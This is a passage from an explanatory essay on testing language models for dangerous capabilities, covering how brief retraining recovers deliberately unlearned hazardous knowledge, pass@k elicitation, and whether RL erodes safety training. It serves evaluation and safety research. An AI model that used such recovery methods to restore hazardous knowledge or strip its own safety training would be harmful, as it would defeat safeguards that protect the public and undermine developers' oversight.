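Laboratories test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and the right test depends on where RL's gains come from. If later training can restore an ability, a low score from the finished assistant is little reassurance. Testers should also try good prompts on the base model, and briefly fine-tune the assistant on relevant examples before testing it again. These extra tests matter most for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can retrain them.

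Prompting alone may not reveal a suppressed ability. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), several recovery methods that did not retrain the model failed to bring back forgotten knowledge, but retraining succeeded. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) briefly retrained several models that had been trained to forget hazardous knowledge. The models started at about 40% on WMDP, a test of that knowledge, and all their scores rose. The paper's own unlearning method generally slowed the recovery but did not prevent it.

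If RL makes latent abilities reliable, testers should give the model many attempts at each task, especially where an attacker could easily tell which attempt had worked, as with a program that breaks into a computer. Testing the base model this way could also provide a warning before RL begins, since Bansal and colleagues found that base models with a higher pass@k generally had a higher pass@k after RL.

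If RL creates new abilities, testing the starting model cannot establish the limits of the trained one, so the laboratory has to repeat its tests during and after RL. The tasks to watch would be those at the edge of what the model can already do, because Zhang and colleagues found gains in ability only when the RL training used such problems.

### The cost of safety training

The gap between the two RL models may be the most useful figure in the four-model comparison for a developer. In the invented example, safety fine-tuning first lowered the score by 15 points, but after RL the aligned copy was only 5 points behind the unaligned one. The lasting safety tax is therefore 5 points, plus the computing power that RL used to repair the damage. If a developer runs safety fine-tuning last, the model loses the full 15 points.

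Gentler safety training is an alternative to RL only if restoration explains a large share of RL's gains. Otherwise, weakening safety training would reduce refusals for almost no gain in reasoning. The developer also has to measure refusals in all four models, because RL might restore reasoning by undoing the safety training. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* found that guardrails survived RLVR, but it reported reasoning scores mainly to check that RLVR had not harmed reasoning.
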